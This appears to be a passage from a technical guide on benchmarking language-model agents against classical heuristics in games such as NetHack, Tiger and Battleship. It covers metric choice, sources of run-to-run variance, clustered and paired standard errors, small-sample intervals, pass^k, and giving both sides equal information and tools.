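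The 80% figure is not comparable with a win rate from ordinary play. Antithesis makes tools that search for bugs by running a program in many different ways. Its system runs software deterministically, so the same inputs always produce the same result. If a character dies on turn 5,000, a search can return to turn 4,990 by loading a saved state or replaying the same inputs from the start, then try something else. Ryan and colleagues describe their method as exploration and search, which strongly implies that it tries many versions of a game and needs only one to succeed.

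To see how large the difference can be, suppose a player has to choose between two doors ten times. Each time, one door leads onward and the other kills the player, with no clue as to which is which.

| Way of playing | Result |
|---|---|
| One life, best possible policy | Wins 1 game in 1,024 |
| Search that returns to the last choice after a death | Always finds a winning path, after 15 door openings on average |

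A winning path exists on every seed, so the search wins every game, but no player with a single life could win more than 0.1% of games. The search wins more because each death reveals what is behind a door and it can then replay the same game with that knowledge, not because it is better at choosing doors.

A search can find favourable random events as well as routes. In NetHack, waiting a turn or taking another step can change which random number determines the outcome of the next attack. After enough tries, the search may find a sequence of actions for which the monster keeps missing. SWAGGINZZZ gained a similar advantage by predicting the random numbers.

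This kind of search suits software testing well, because a tester needs only one sequence of inputs that triggers a bug and can replay it as often as needed. It also helps determine whether a generated dungeon can be won. The 80% is a lower limit for that purpose, since a search that fails within five minutes doesn't prove that no winning path exists.

Ryan and colleagues credit the result to combining their search system with capable AI agents, which can write a partial description of how to play and leave the search to fill in the rest. The result therefore doesn't show that classical search beats language models. Comparing the combined system with Astra's would require testing both on the same new seeds and characters, with one life per game and no returning to an earlier point in the game.

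## Choosing metrics and the number of runs

The NetHack results include one win in three games for GPT-6 Astra and a median score from up to 4,096 games for AutoAscend. These figures measure different things and differ greatly in precision. A useful comparison needs a metric that fits the decision it will inform and enough episodes to tell a real difference from luck.

### What each metric measures

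| Metric | Question |
|---|---|
| Mean reward | How much does the policy earn on average? |
| Regret | How much does it lose compared with a stated better policy? |
| Success rate | How often does it reach a fixed target? |
| Worst result | How bad can an episode get? |
| Invalid actions | How often does it fail to give a legal move? |
| Cost per episode | How much money, time or computing does it use? |

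In a simulation, experimenters can make regret less noisy by calculating it from expected payouts instead of actual ones. In the five-armed bandit, each pull of a bad arm then adds 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 to regret, so an agent that makes 30 such pulls has a regret of 6, whatever its actual payouts. Experimenters can also detect a problem in fewer runs by counting a specific error, such as suffix failures, than by measuring reward.

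Readers can't interpret an invalid-action rate well unless they know how the harness handles invalid actions. If 2% of a model's replies contain no legal move, 64% of 50-move episodes will include at least one such reply. Asking the model again uses a few extra tokens, whereas ending the episode limits the success rate to 36%. Chattopadhayay and Halder log every fallback to the default action and leave its effect in the score, so the result reflects what a user would get.

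Cost matters because a better score may not be worth the money. Suppose a model scores 5 points more than a rule, each point is worth 10 cents, and the model costs 60 cents per episode. The rule is then better by 10 cents per episode. Average cost can also hide some very expensive episodes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) ran agents five times on each task and found that token use varied widely between runs, especially on GAIA, a set of web-browsing and research tasks.

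### When the ranking depends on the metric

Policy A earns 100 in nine episodes out of ten and 0 in the tenth. Policy B always earns 85.

| Metric | Policy A | Policy B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 90 | 85 | A |
| Median | 100 | 85 | A |
| Success rate, target 90 | 90% | 0% | A |
| Success rate, target 80 | 90% | 100% | B |
| Worst result | 0 | 85 | B |
| Eight episodes in a row above 80 | 43% | 100% | B |

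The mean is a good metric for an operator who plays many episodes and can tolerate a bad one. A earns less in total than B 26% of the time over ten episodes, and 4% of the time over 100. B is the better choice for an operator who could not survive a single episode with a score of zero.

A short test may miss A's weakness, since five runs have a 59% chance of containing no failure. The worst observed result also tends to fall as the number of runs grows, so it is comparable only between policies tested with the same number of runs. The average of the worst tenth of episodes is steadier.

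On a benchmark with many tasks, one extreme score can also dominate the mean. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from Atari video games, with scores scaled so that random play gets 0 and an average person gets 1. Two algorithms scored above 50 on a single game. Across 55 games, that score adds more than 0.9 to an algorithm's mean, which is close to the mean of 1 for human-level play on every game. The median can be too insensitive, since scoring zero on nearly half of the games leaves it unchanged.

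Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of all runs and averages the rest. Extreme scores have little effect on it, and it needs fewer runs than the median to detect an improvement. But it gives policy A a score of 100 because it drops all of that policy's failures. It therefore summarizes typical performance well but is a poor choice where rare failures matter. Rabanser and colleagues similarly keep safety out of their overall reliability score, because averaging would hide the catastrophes of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes one in the other 1%.

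### Scaling scores between reference policies

Tasks use different units, so researchers often rescale scores:

scaled score = (score − lower reference) / (upper reference − lower reference)

Suppose random play earns 20, a heuristic 80, a language model 85 and the optimal policy 90. A full-information oracle earns 120.

| Lower reference | Upper reference | Heuristic | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
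| Random play | Optimal policy | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Heuristic | Optimal policy | 0 | 0.50 |
| Heuristic | Full-information oracle | 0 | 0.13 |

The model closes half of the gap between the heuristic and the upper reference, but it gains only 0.07 on the scale that starts at random play. The gain is small on that scale because the heuristic already achieves most of the possible improvement over random play. The fraction of the gap closed is more useful to someone who already has the heuristic, as long as a player without the hidden information could reach the upper reference.

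Dividing by a small gap between the heuristic and the optimum also magnifies noise. If the gap is 10 points and the 95% interval for the model's lead runs from 1 to 9 points, the share of the gap that the model closes could be anything from 10% to 90%. When the heuristic is within a point of the optimum, chance can produce a scaled score of 5 or −5 and distort an average over tasks. If the tasks share a unit, dividing the total gain across tasks by the total gap avoids this problem. Publishing the raw scores lets readers try other scales.

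### Where the variation comes from

**Task instances** differ in difficulty. One Battleship board has its ships in likelier places than another, and one demand series is easier to forecast.

**Random events** within an episode, such as a misleading sound in Tiger, help or hurt even on the same instance.

**Model sampling** makes a language model give different answers to the same prompt. Setting the temperature to zero should prevent this but in practice does not, partly because rounding errors depend on how a provider's hardware groups requests. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of one model on the same software bug at temperature zero. The replies were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The agents went on to look in different places, and only one fixed the bug.

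Random variation between replies matters most when a single reply shapes everything that follows. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) describes sending the same request for a simulator program 50 times, with only 18 of the replies matching the true environment exactly. Tests of an agent that writes its program before play therefore need to include several freshly written programs, because 100 episodes with one program are poor evidence of how the next one will perform.

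**Changes behind an API** occur when a provider alters the model or the software that serves it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks of 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months. The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. If an experimenter tests one prompt in March and another in June, a change between the tests can look like an effect of the prompt. Alternating the two prompts over the same days avoids this.

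*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, unless the lower temperature is itself of interest. For example, a model might answer true-or-false questions on which its chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, it always gives its more likely answer, so it is always right on half of the questions and always wrong on the rest. The variance of a single answer's score is 1/4 at either setting. Asking each question many times and averaging the scores can reduce this to 1/12 at normal temperature, but not at temperature zero, where the model gives the same answer every time.

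### Why repeated runs on one board are not new boards

The standard deviation describes how much scores vary between episodes, and the standard error describes the uncertainty of their average. For independent episodes, the standard error is the standard deviation divided by √n. With a standard deviation of 20, 25 episodes give a standard error of 4 and a 95% interval of about ±8. Confusing the two can make results look much more or less certain than they are. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), a test of agents in unfamiliar games, states that its ± figures are standard deviations.

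The formula fails when episodes share a board. Suppose scores vary between boards with a standard deviation of 16 and between runs on the same board with one of 12. The variances add up, 256 + 144 = 400, so single episodes on random boards have a standard deviation of 20. With m boards and k runs on each, the true standard error is

√(256/m + 144/(mk))

Here are three ways to spend 54 episodes:

| Design | True standard error | Standard error if treated as independent |
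|---|---|---|
| 54 boards, one run each | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 18 boards, three runs each | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| One board, 54 runs | 16.1 | 1.6 |

The last row is by far the least precise, although it looks the most precise. More runs on that board could not bring its true standard error below 16. Grand and colleagues' Battleship experiment has the same layout as the middle row, and Sandfuchs and colleagues' experiment, which used three maps, is close to the last row. In *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test of models that interpret video, three seeds moved one model's scores by less than half a point. Its researchers likewise caution that this is no basis for comparing models, because the choice of test items matters more.

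Clustered standard errors correct the mistake. Starting from the ordinary squared standard error, Miller's formula adds a term for every pair of runs that share a cluster, here a board:

SE² (clustered) = SE² (ordinary) + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

If runs on the same board tend to score above or below the average together, the products of their deviations from it are mostly positive, which makes the clustered standard error larger. When every board has the same number of runs, computing the standard error from the board averages gives almost the same answer. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

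Clustering results by task can undo a ranking. Terminal-Bench 2.0 gives agents 89 computer tasks, with at least five attempts at each. With five attempts per task and a 65% success rate, the standard error would be 2.3 points if all 445 attempts were independent. If all attempts at a given task had the same result, there would be only 89 independent observations, and the standard error would be 5.1 points. A LessWrong post, *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, reports that after clustering by task, 24 of the 25 gaps between neighbouring leaderboard entries were no larger than noise.

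New boards therefore usually help more than reruns. In Miller's example, where difficulty is evenly spread, running every question twice cuts the variance by a third, while doubling the number of questions cuts it by half. Reruns help less when the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that comes from differences between tasks, is higher. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured values from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, depending on the model. Three runs per task instead of one would cut the variance by about 46% at 0.30 and 15% at 0.77.

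### Pairing on common seeds

If two policies play the same boards with the same random events, much of the luck cancels when the experimenter subtracts one score from the other. If both policies have standard deviation σ and their scores have correlation ρ, the number of pairs needed to detect a difference δ is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2σ²(1 − ρ) / δ²

The 1.96 comes from a 5% significance test and the 0.84 from 80% power, meaning the experiment would detect a true difference of that size four times out of five. Without pairing, ρ is zero and n is the number of episodes per policy.

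With a standard deviation of 20, detecting a 5-point difference takes 7.84 × 800/25, or about 251 episodes per policy. If paired scores correlate at 0.8, the 800 falls to 160, and about 51 pairs are enough.

| Difference to detect | Unpaired, per policy | Pairs at ρ = 0.5 | Pairs at ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,568 | 784 | 314 |
| 5 points | 251 | 126 | 51 |
| 10 points | 63 | 32 | 13 |

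Detecting a difference half as large requires four times as many runs. For the smallest samples, the normal approximation behind the formula slightly underestimates the number of pairs needed, and adding two or three pairs corrects for this.

In a comparison with a classical rule, running the rule for many more episodes also reduces the number of language-model episodes needed. A base-stock rule can play 100,000 episodes in seconds, which gives its average almost exactly. Nearly all the uncertainty then comes from the language model, and about 126 model episodes are enough even without pairing.

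The correlation between paired outcomes depends on how alike the policies are. In *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, Sharma (2025) measured correlations between 0.68 and 0.99 over 22 seeds in a simulated economy, with and without a universal basic income. In the same 44 runs, the basic income lowered the Gini coefficient for wealth by an estimated 0.039. The 95% interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing and −0.097 to 0.018 without, so only the paired interval excluded zero. But Sharma's two policies differed only in the basic income, whereas a language model and a short formula may do badly on different episodes. A pilot of about 20 pairs is therefore a better guide than a correlation from a different simulator.

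Pairing can't remove a model's own sampling noise. In the board example, if two language-model agents responded to the boards in the same way but each had independent run-to-run noise with a standard deviation of 12, their scores would correlate at 0.64, and detecting a 5-point difference would take 91 pairs. If one of them were a rule that always does the same thing on a given board, 46 pairs would be enough.

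When each run is scored as a success or failure, comparing two policies depends on the seeds where one succeeds and the other fails. The McNemar test, which *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) applies to agents under different settings, checks whether those seeds split more unevenly than coin flips would. Chattopadhayay and Halder's unaided GPT-4o chose correctly on 32 of 40 Tiger seeds, and the version with an exact belief chose correctly on 38. If the assisted agent failed only where the unaided one also failed, the split is 6 to 0 and the p-value is 0.03. If the unaided agent succeeded on both seeds where the assisted one failed, the split is 8 to 2 and the p-value is 0.11. The totals are consistent with both cases, which is a good reason to publish the result for each seed.

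### When pairing fails

Giving two agents the same seed doesn't guarantee that they face the same random events. Many simulators draw all random numbers in order from one sequence. Suppose two agents play the restarting version of Tiger with the same seed, and one opens a door after two sounds while the other listens a third time. The next random number places a new tiger for the first agent and produces a sound for the second. From then on, the same seed no longer gives them the same random events. NetHack has the same problem.

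The remedy is to tie each random number to an event instead of to its place in the sequence. For example, demand in week 12 can depend only on the seed and the label "demand, week 12", so the agent's earlier orders don't change it. Sakib (2026) does this in *Luck Is Not Skill* for an office agent whose tools sometimes fail. The label combines the tool, the record it acts on and how many times the agent has already made that call, so an unrelated extra action doesn't change which other calls fail. The agents can still end up in different situations. The same demand may arrive when one agent's shop is fully stocked and another's is out of stock. Their policies cause this difference, so the comparison should include it.

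If the correlation between the two agents' scores is about zero, a paired experiment is roughly as precise as an unpaired one. If the correlation is negative, pairing makes the comparison less precise. In the earlier example, where exactly one of two corridors is open, an agent that always tries the left corridor first and an agent that always tries the right one first have opposite luck on every map. The variance of their paired difference is twice that of an unpaired comparison, so the experimenter would need twice as many maps for the same precision.

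### Intervals for small samples

The bootstrap is a way to calculate an interval without assuming a bell-shaped distribution:

1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the observed results, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Calculate the metric on this sample.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the answers.

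Resampling should match the design of the experiment. If there are three runs on each of 18 boards, the experimenter should resample whole boards, keeping the three runs on each board together. If the seeds are paired, the experimenter should also keep both scores for each seed together.

Miller treats the questions as a sample from a larger population, while Agarwal and colleagues keep the list of games fixed and resample only the runs within each game. The right choice depends on the claim. Keeping the games fixed is enough to claim that an agent is better on these 26 games. A claim about similar games also has to allow for a different set of games, which widens the confidence interval.

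Researchers also disagree about when to use the bootstrap. Miller considers it unnecessary for a simple average over many questions. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends it as the default and suggests checking whether the data allow a Student's t interval, which can be narrower. The two recommendations suit different experiments, since scores in small sequential tasks are often skewed. Neither method makes up for a very small sample. Agarwal and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals from three runs per game were too narrow, while ten runs were enough in their tests.

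The bootstrap can't measure uncertainty when every result is the same. If an agent succeeds in all 54 episodes, every resample also has a 100% success rate, and the interval is 100% to 100%. An exact calculation avoids this. A policy with failure rate f completes 54 independent runs without a failure with probability (1 − f)⁵⁴, which stays above 5% until f reaches about 5.5%. That value is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate, and it is roughly 3/n for n independent runs. If the 54 runs come from 18 boards and each board always gives the same result, there are only 18 independent observations and the limit is about 15%.

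The same caution applies to agents that never succeed. *GVGAI-LLM* (2025), a benchmark of small video games, uses Wilson intervals, which remain usable near 0% and 100%. For an agent with no wins in 25 episodes, the interval extends up to a 13% win rate. For one win in three attempts, such as Astra's in NetHack, an exact 95% interval runs from about 1% to 91%, and this does not account for stopping after the win.

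An interval should also be for the quantity that the claim is about. Chattopadhayay and Halder write that the assisted agent's mean return in Tiger has the only interval that excludes zero, but their table gives that interval as −4.4 to 8.2, which includes zero. Even if the statement were correct, it would not compare the agents, because that requires an interval for the difference between their mean returns.

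Results for both policies should also be summarized the same way. With a standard deviation of 20, the best of five runs is on average 23 points above the mean, so comparing one agent's best run with another's average would show a large lead even if the two were equally good. Agarwal and colleagues found a published case in which CURL, a learning algorithm, seemed better than an older one called DER partly because CURL's score was a maximum over several evaluations. When DER was scored the same way, it did far better than CURL. Comparing a single run of one system with the median of five runs of another, as in the ARC-AGI-3 preview, is less biased but doesn't measure how much luck affected the single run.

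### Succeeding every time

An operator who relies on an agent every day needs to know how consistently it succeeds. To measure this, *τ-bench* (2024), a customer-service benchmark, introduced pass^k, the probability that k independent attempts at a task all succeed. The older pass@k is the probability that at least one attempt succeeds. An agent with a 90% success rate per run has a 0.9⁸ ≈ 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

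For a task with c successes in n runs, the estimate of pass^k is the share of possible groups of k runs that contain no failure, C(c, k)/C(n, k). With ten runs and k = 8, the estimate is 100% after ten successes, 20% after nine and 2% after eight. It is correct on average but extremely noisy for a single task, so a reliable estimate requires many tasks or many more than k runs per task.

Averaged over tasks, pass^k can also differ between two agents with the same success rate. An agent with a 90% chance of solving each task has a pass^8 of 43%, while an agent that always solves 90% of the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass^8 of 90%.

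Current models fall between these extremes. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models 507 office tasks, in which a simulated customer reveals some facts only when asked, and ran each task 20 times:

| Model | Average success | At least one success in 20 | Success in all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | – | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | – | 17.6% |
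| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 10.9% |

Opus 5 must be very dependable on about half of the tasks, because if it had the same 66.5% chance on every task, it would almost never succeed 20 times in a row. Kimi-K3's average is only nine points lower, but it is dependable on far fewer tasks.

In hidden-state tasks, a low pass^k can come from bad luck as well as inconsistent behaviour. The lead-of-two rule in Tiger always makes the same choice given the same observations, but it picks the safe door only 97% of the time, so its chance of picking the safe door eight times in a row is 78%. A language model's pass^8 should be compared with that 78%, not with 100%. If all eight attempts use the same seed, the rule gives the same result every time, and its pass^8 equals its 97% success rate. A report therefore has to state whether the seed changes between attempts.

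### Measured variation between runs

Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 attempts at fixing software bugs by running each of 12 configurations ten times on 500 bugs. Six other sources report smaller sets of reruns. *The Price of an Explanation* (2026) covers a search system that contains a language model, with the system's seeds and starting samples held fixed. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) covers agents that trace computer failures to their cause. *AgentLens* (2026) tests coding agents, *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) tests agents that work with images and tools, *cua-speedrun* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer, and *ORAgentBench* (2026) tests agents that solve operations-research problems.

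| Source | Agent | Runs | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bjarnason and colleagues | Three open-weight models | 10 | Standard deviation 0.7–1.8 points |
| *The Price of an Explanation* | One configuration, 120 tasks | 8 | 63.3–68.3, standard deviation 1.9 |
| *Free to Look, Free to Reason* | Codex with the weaker model, Luna | 3 | 62%, 69% and 76% |
| *Free to Look, Free to Reason* | Codex with the stronger model, Sol | 3 | 86.7–87.8% |
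| *AgentLens* | GLM-5.1, 32 scenarios | 5 | Standard deviation 0.9 |
| *MM-ToolSandBox* | GPT-5.4 | 3 | Standard deviation 1.2 points |
| *cua-speedrun* | Astra, 50 tasks | 5 | Standard deviation 1.8 points |
| *ORAgentBench* | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 107 tasks | 3 | 47 tasks solved at least once, 14 every time |

An agent's average score can be stable across runs even when its results on individual tasks are not. GLM-5.1's overall score hardly changed between runs, but 16 of its 32 scenarios passed in some runs and failed in others, and these changes largely cancelled out. Astra scored the same in all five runs on 48 of 50 tasks, but its tasks were short, with about six batches of actions each.

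Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, using two benchmarks with one harness for each. They found that consistency remained low and overall reliability had improved only slightly, although accuracy had risen greatly. These results and Astra's suggest that consistency depends heavily on the task, and that experimenters should measure it on their own task before choosing the number of runs.

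The small standard deviations in the table are also easy to misapply to benchmarks with fewer tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes nine runs per agent at their median standard deviation of 1.5 points. Each run covers 500 tasks, for a total of 4,500 episodes per agent. On a benchmark with 25 equally unpredictable tasks, the standard deviation of a full run would be about 6.7 points, and detecting even a 5-point improvement would take 29 runs. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) argues that about five runs already help a great deal in question answering, but that games against opponents need more because each move changes what the opponent does next.

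A language-model judge can also add noise to the scores. When the judge in *MM-ToolSandBox* graded the same recordings three times, the standard deviations were 0.8 to 0.95 points, nearly as large as those from rerunning the agents. Most of the games and simulations in the six cases avoid this noise because a program calculates the score.

### A table for reporting results

Miller recommends publishing the number of questions and clusters, the standard errors, the paired differences and the correlation between scores. The table below adds entries for sequential tasks. Experimenters should fill in the design rows, including the number of episodes, before the first run so that they can't stop running episodes when the result looks good.

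| Entry | Classical heuristic | Language-model agent | Paired difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Design** | | | |
| Version, settings and dates of the runs | | | – |
| Number of task instances × runs on each | | | |
| What a seed fixes, and whether actions can shift later events | | | – |
| Smallest difference worth detecting, and the power to detect it | – | – | |
| **Results** | | | |
| Mean reward, with 95% interval | | | |
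| Scaled score, with both reference policies named | | | |
| Regret, with the reference policy named | | | |
| Successes out of episodes, with 95% interval | | | |
| pass^k, with k and what changes between attempts | | | |
| Worst result, and average of the worst tenth | | | |
| Invalid actions per 100 moves, and the harness's response | | | |
| Cost per episode: average and highest | | | |
| Correlation between paired scores | – | – | |
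| Episodes left out or repeated, with reasons | | | |

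## Giving both sides the same information, tools and tuning

With enough episodes, an experimenter can show that a language-model agent scores higher than a heuristic, but not why. The agent may make better decisions, or it may have had more information, more attempts or more help from its developers. To separate these explanations, the experimenter has to state which components count as part of each side and which conditions are the same for both.

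### What belongs to the contestant

Zhu and colleagues call these two statements the candidate boundary and the condition policy. The boundary separates what is being tested from its surroundings. The policy sets whether each condition outside the boundary stays fixed or varies on purpose. Any other important difference is a confound, a rival explanation for the result.

Whether a component should be held fixed depends on what is being compared. If the comparison is between models, the prompt, memory and parser are test conditions and should be the same for every model. If it is between complete agents, these components are part of each agent, and its developers may change them.

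Zhu and colleagues write about comparisons between language models. A rule can't use a prompt, but a base-stock rule and a model can both receive the same stock record and return an order size. The experimenter can compare only the parts that turn the record into an order, or compare complete systems, such as a rule with its forecasting code and an agent with its tools.

### What to match and what to declare

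| What may differ | How to equalise it | When to leave the difference and declare it |
|---|---|---|
| Task description | Give the model every fact the rule's author used, including the scoring | To test how well general knowledge replaces instructions |
| Known parameters | Give them to both, or have both estimate them from the same history | When the rule serves only as an upper bound |
| Source code | Let both developers read it, or neither | To measure what reading it is worth |
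| Memory | Give both the same record of past events | When record-keeping is part of the system under test |
| Allowed actions | Give both the same legal moves and ready-made skills | When finding legal moves is part of the task |
| Retries | Allow both the same attempts under the same conditions | When the deployed system could also retry |
| Computing cost | Set equal budgets | When the report gives cost beside every score |
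| Developer effort | Allow equal hours and tuning episodes | When the rule is a standard one that people use untuned |

Experimenters cannot remove what a model learned before the experiment. In *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026) compared policies that Gemini 3 Pro wrote as programs with reinforcement learning from scratch. They call the comparison "intentionally asymmetric" because they wanted to know how far a model's earlier training can replace practice. The programs matched or beat the best reinforcement-learning method in 15 of 19 environments.

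The researchers still limited the model's advantage in background knowledge by giving it no transition rules or internet access and by searching its programs for copied solutions. One program contained a maze layout from public documentation, so they switched to a new maze. A hand-written rule also reflects its author's knowledge, so the gap is smaller when the model is compared with one.

In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra write programs for 16 tasks, with and without access to the environment's source code. Average scores were higher with access in eight tasks, lower in three and the same in five. Several of the differences are tiny, and each average comes from only three runs, so this is weak evidence that access helps in general.

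Access to a task's code can help in FourRooms, a navigation task where the agent sees only a 7×7 area. The code shows that each internal wall has exactly one opening, so a program written with this knowledge can treat the rest of a wall as solid once it has found the opening. The program needed 28.4 actions on average, compared with 34.4 for programs written without the code. A frontier-exploration rule could also be written to use this fact, so a fair comparison would provide it to both sides.

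A heuristic that keeps a running count has a form of memory that a model lacks if it sees only the latest observation. A model given a long history may still lose an important observation when the harness shortens the text. The harness can give both sides the same counts, or the heuristic can calculate its counts from the same log the model reads.

Most heuristic rules choose from a list of legal moves, so they never make an illegal one. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla et al., 2026) reports that 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in a chess competition came from illegal moves. Having the model write a program that checks its moves raised its average reward on 16 one-player games from 0.673 to 0.745, above the 0.707 of the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a language model has no such check, part of a rule's lead over it may come from the list of legal moves.

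Retrying after an unreadable reply fixes the format, but replaying a failed episode changes the success rate into pass@k, a more generous measure that counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. Zhu and colleagues note that a provider's content filter can block a request before the model answers. Logs should list blocked requests separately from the model's own failures.

Developer effort is the hardest item to equalise, because few researchers record it. Zhang and colleagues limit Astra to 1,600 episodes during development, including failed tests, and then test the finished program on new seeds. A developer tuning a base-stock rule could have the same allowance, which is enough to try 16 safety factors for 100 episodes each.

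Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SimpleEvol*, propose an index of how much human design surrounds a model that writes heuristics:

M + K + log₁₀(1 + Q)

M is the number of components that decide which candidate program goes to the model next, K is the number of different kinds of request, and Q is the total number of model calls. On this index, the paper's own framework scores 6.0 and an older one, EoH, scores 8.9. The index describes a framework's structure but doesn't measure the hours people spent on it, so a comparison still needs a record of working time.

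### Should the model have tools?

Some researchers ban tools because they want to measure the model's own decisions, and if a solver chooses the moves, the score mostly reflects the solver. Others reply that deployed agents can run code, so a test that forbids it measures a system that nobody will use.

*AlgoWorlds* (Xu, Wang and Meng, 2026) tested models without code or solvers on 120 hidden optimisation problems, each presented in two ways. In one type of problem, the agent assigns delivery jobs to vehicles. Each look-up uses part of a limited budget, and the agent then makes a single final decision.

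| Model | Feasible decision | Optimal decision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.3% | 38.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.5% | 38.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.1% | 32.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 87.8% | 26.4% |

A feasible decision satisfies all the constraints, but it may cost more than necessary. In one case, Sol chose a route that was faster than the optimal one but had expensive transfers, which raised the total cost by 63%. Optimality is a strict standard, though. On a scale where a chosen suboptimal decision scores 0 and the optimum scores 1, Sol averaged 0.75.

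Missing information explains only a small part of the gap. In 90% of its runs, Sol collected enough information for an exact solver to find the optimum, but Sol missed the optimum in 58% of those runs.

Xu and colleagues used exact algorithms to find the optimal solutions for scoring. The algorithms take between about 33,000 and 67 million elementary operations per problem, which is easy for a computer but far too many for a model to write out. They acknowledge that code or a solver might improve the results. The 38% therefore measures how well the models optimise unaided, and is little evidence of how a late-2026 agent that can write its own solver would perform.

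Both sides of the dispute have a point, because the right design depends on the question. Banning tools suits a test of what a model can do unaided. Someone choosing a system to deploy should allow every tool the system will have in use. To find out whether the model adds anything to a rule, the experimenter should keep the tools the same with and without the model.

Zhu and colleagues also accept production agents in comparisons of complete systems. But they warn against using one as the common harness for comparing models, because its developers may have designed it for a particular model.

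A model may not use a tool it is given. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (January 2026) gave models a simulator in which they could test actions before taking them. They rarely used it, and most models outside the GPT-5 family did worse on average when they had it. A report should therefore include how often the agent used each tool.

To test one component, experimenters should keep the other tools the same. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) compares four versions of an ARC-AGI-3 agent that can all run Python, so access to code can't explain differences between them. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) tests whether an agent benefits from choosing its look-ups one at a time by removing that ability while keeping access to Python, the number of look-ups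 and approximate token use the same.

### Crossing the chooser with the support

One experiment can answer all three questions if it separately varies who chooses the action and what support the chooser gets. In an inventory task, there could be three levels of support:

- **Raw history:** past demands, orders and deliveries.
- **Computed belief:** the history, plus estimates of the mean and spread of demand and the stock on its way.
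- **Solver:** all of this, plus five candidate orders with the expected cost of each.

A model, a fixed rule and a random chooser then play the same seeds at each level. With the raw history, the rule orders the amount customers last wanted. With the computed belief, it uses the base-stock formula, and with the solver, it picks the cheapest of the five candidates. The random chooser picks at random from all legal orders, or from the five candidates when it has the solver.

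Suppose these are the average scores:

| Chooser | Raw history | Computed belief | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10 | 10 | 70 |
| Fixed rule | 60 | 75 | 85 |
| Model | 50 | 78 | 84 |

The unaided model scores 50, better than random play but worse than a very simple rule. The best rule scores 85 and the best agent 84, and the rule is also cheaper to deploy. Comparing the model with the rule in the same column shows what the model adds. It scores 3 points higher than the rule when both have the computed belief and 1 point lower when both have the solver.

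With the solver, the model's score rises from 50 to 84. The other rows show that choosing at random from the solver's list scores 70, and always taking the lowest-cost candidate scores 85. An experimenter who tested only the model would not have these comparisons and might conclude that it uses the solver skilfully.

The most important control is to run the fixed rule in the model's place inside the same harness. A short program applies the rule to the same text the model reads, returns its order through the same parser and follows the same limits on turns and retries. If the text lacks a number that the rule needs, the rule can't run, and the experimenter discovers the omission before paying for any model calls. If the rule scores 75 when connected directly to the simulator but 68 through the harness, the harness is lowering the rule's score by 7 points and may be lowering the model's too.

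The greedy rule in Battleship came close to this control, because it chose shots in the same way as the Bayesian hybrids.

Only three of the nine combinations need model calls. But if scores have a standard deviation of 20 and paired scores correlate at 0.5, detecting the model's 3-point lead would take about 350 pairs of episodes.

### Programs that a model writes before play

When a language model writes a program that sets the complete policy before play, the program should be a separate contestant, because its score doesn't measure how well the model would choose moves during play.

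Such programs run quickly and need little compute. *HuGo* (2026) uses them to control a humanoid robot because a language model is too slow to control it directly.

Lou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write a program to play each of their 16 one-player games. The programs averaged 0.870, while GPT-5.2 averaged 0.844 when it chose each move with high reasoning effort. Running the programs cost almost nothing, while the experiments with GPT-5.2 at two reasoning settings cost about $640.

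The average hides an important difference between types of game:

| Game | Program | GPT-5.2, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 0.459 | 1.000 |
| Blackjack | 0.410 | 0.480 |
| Minesweeper | 0.940 | 1.000 |
| Secretary | 0.750 | 0.800 |
| Mastermind | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Guess the Number | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Average of these six games | 0.760 | 0.880 |
| Average of the other ten games | 0.936 | 0.822 |

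GPT-5.2 did better than the programs on the six named games, which have hidden information. The programs' overall lead comes from puzzles in which the player can see everything. Most of GPT-5.2's lead on the six games comes from Bandit, and GPT-5.2 played each game only five times, while each program played 20 times.

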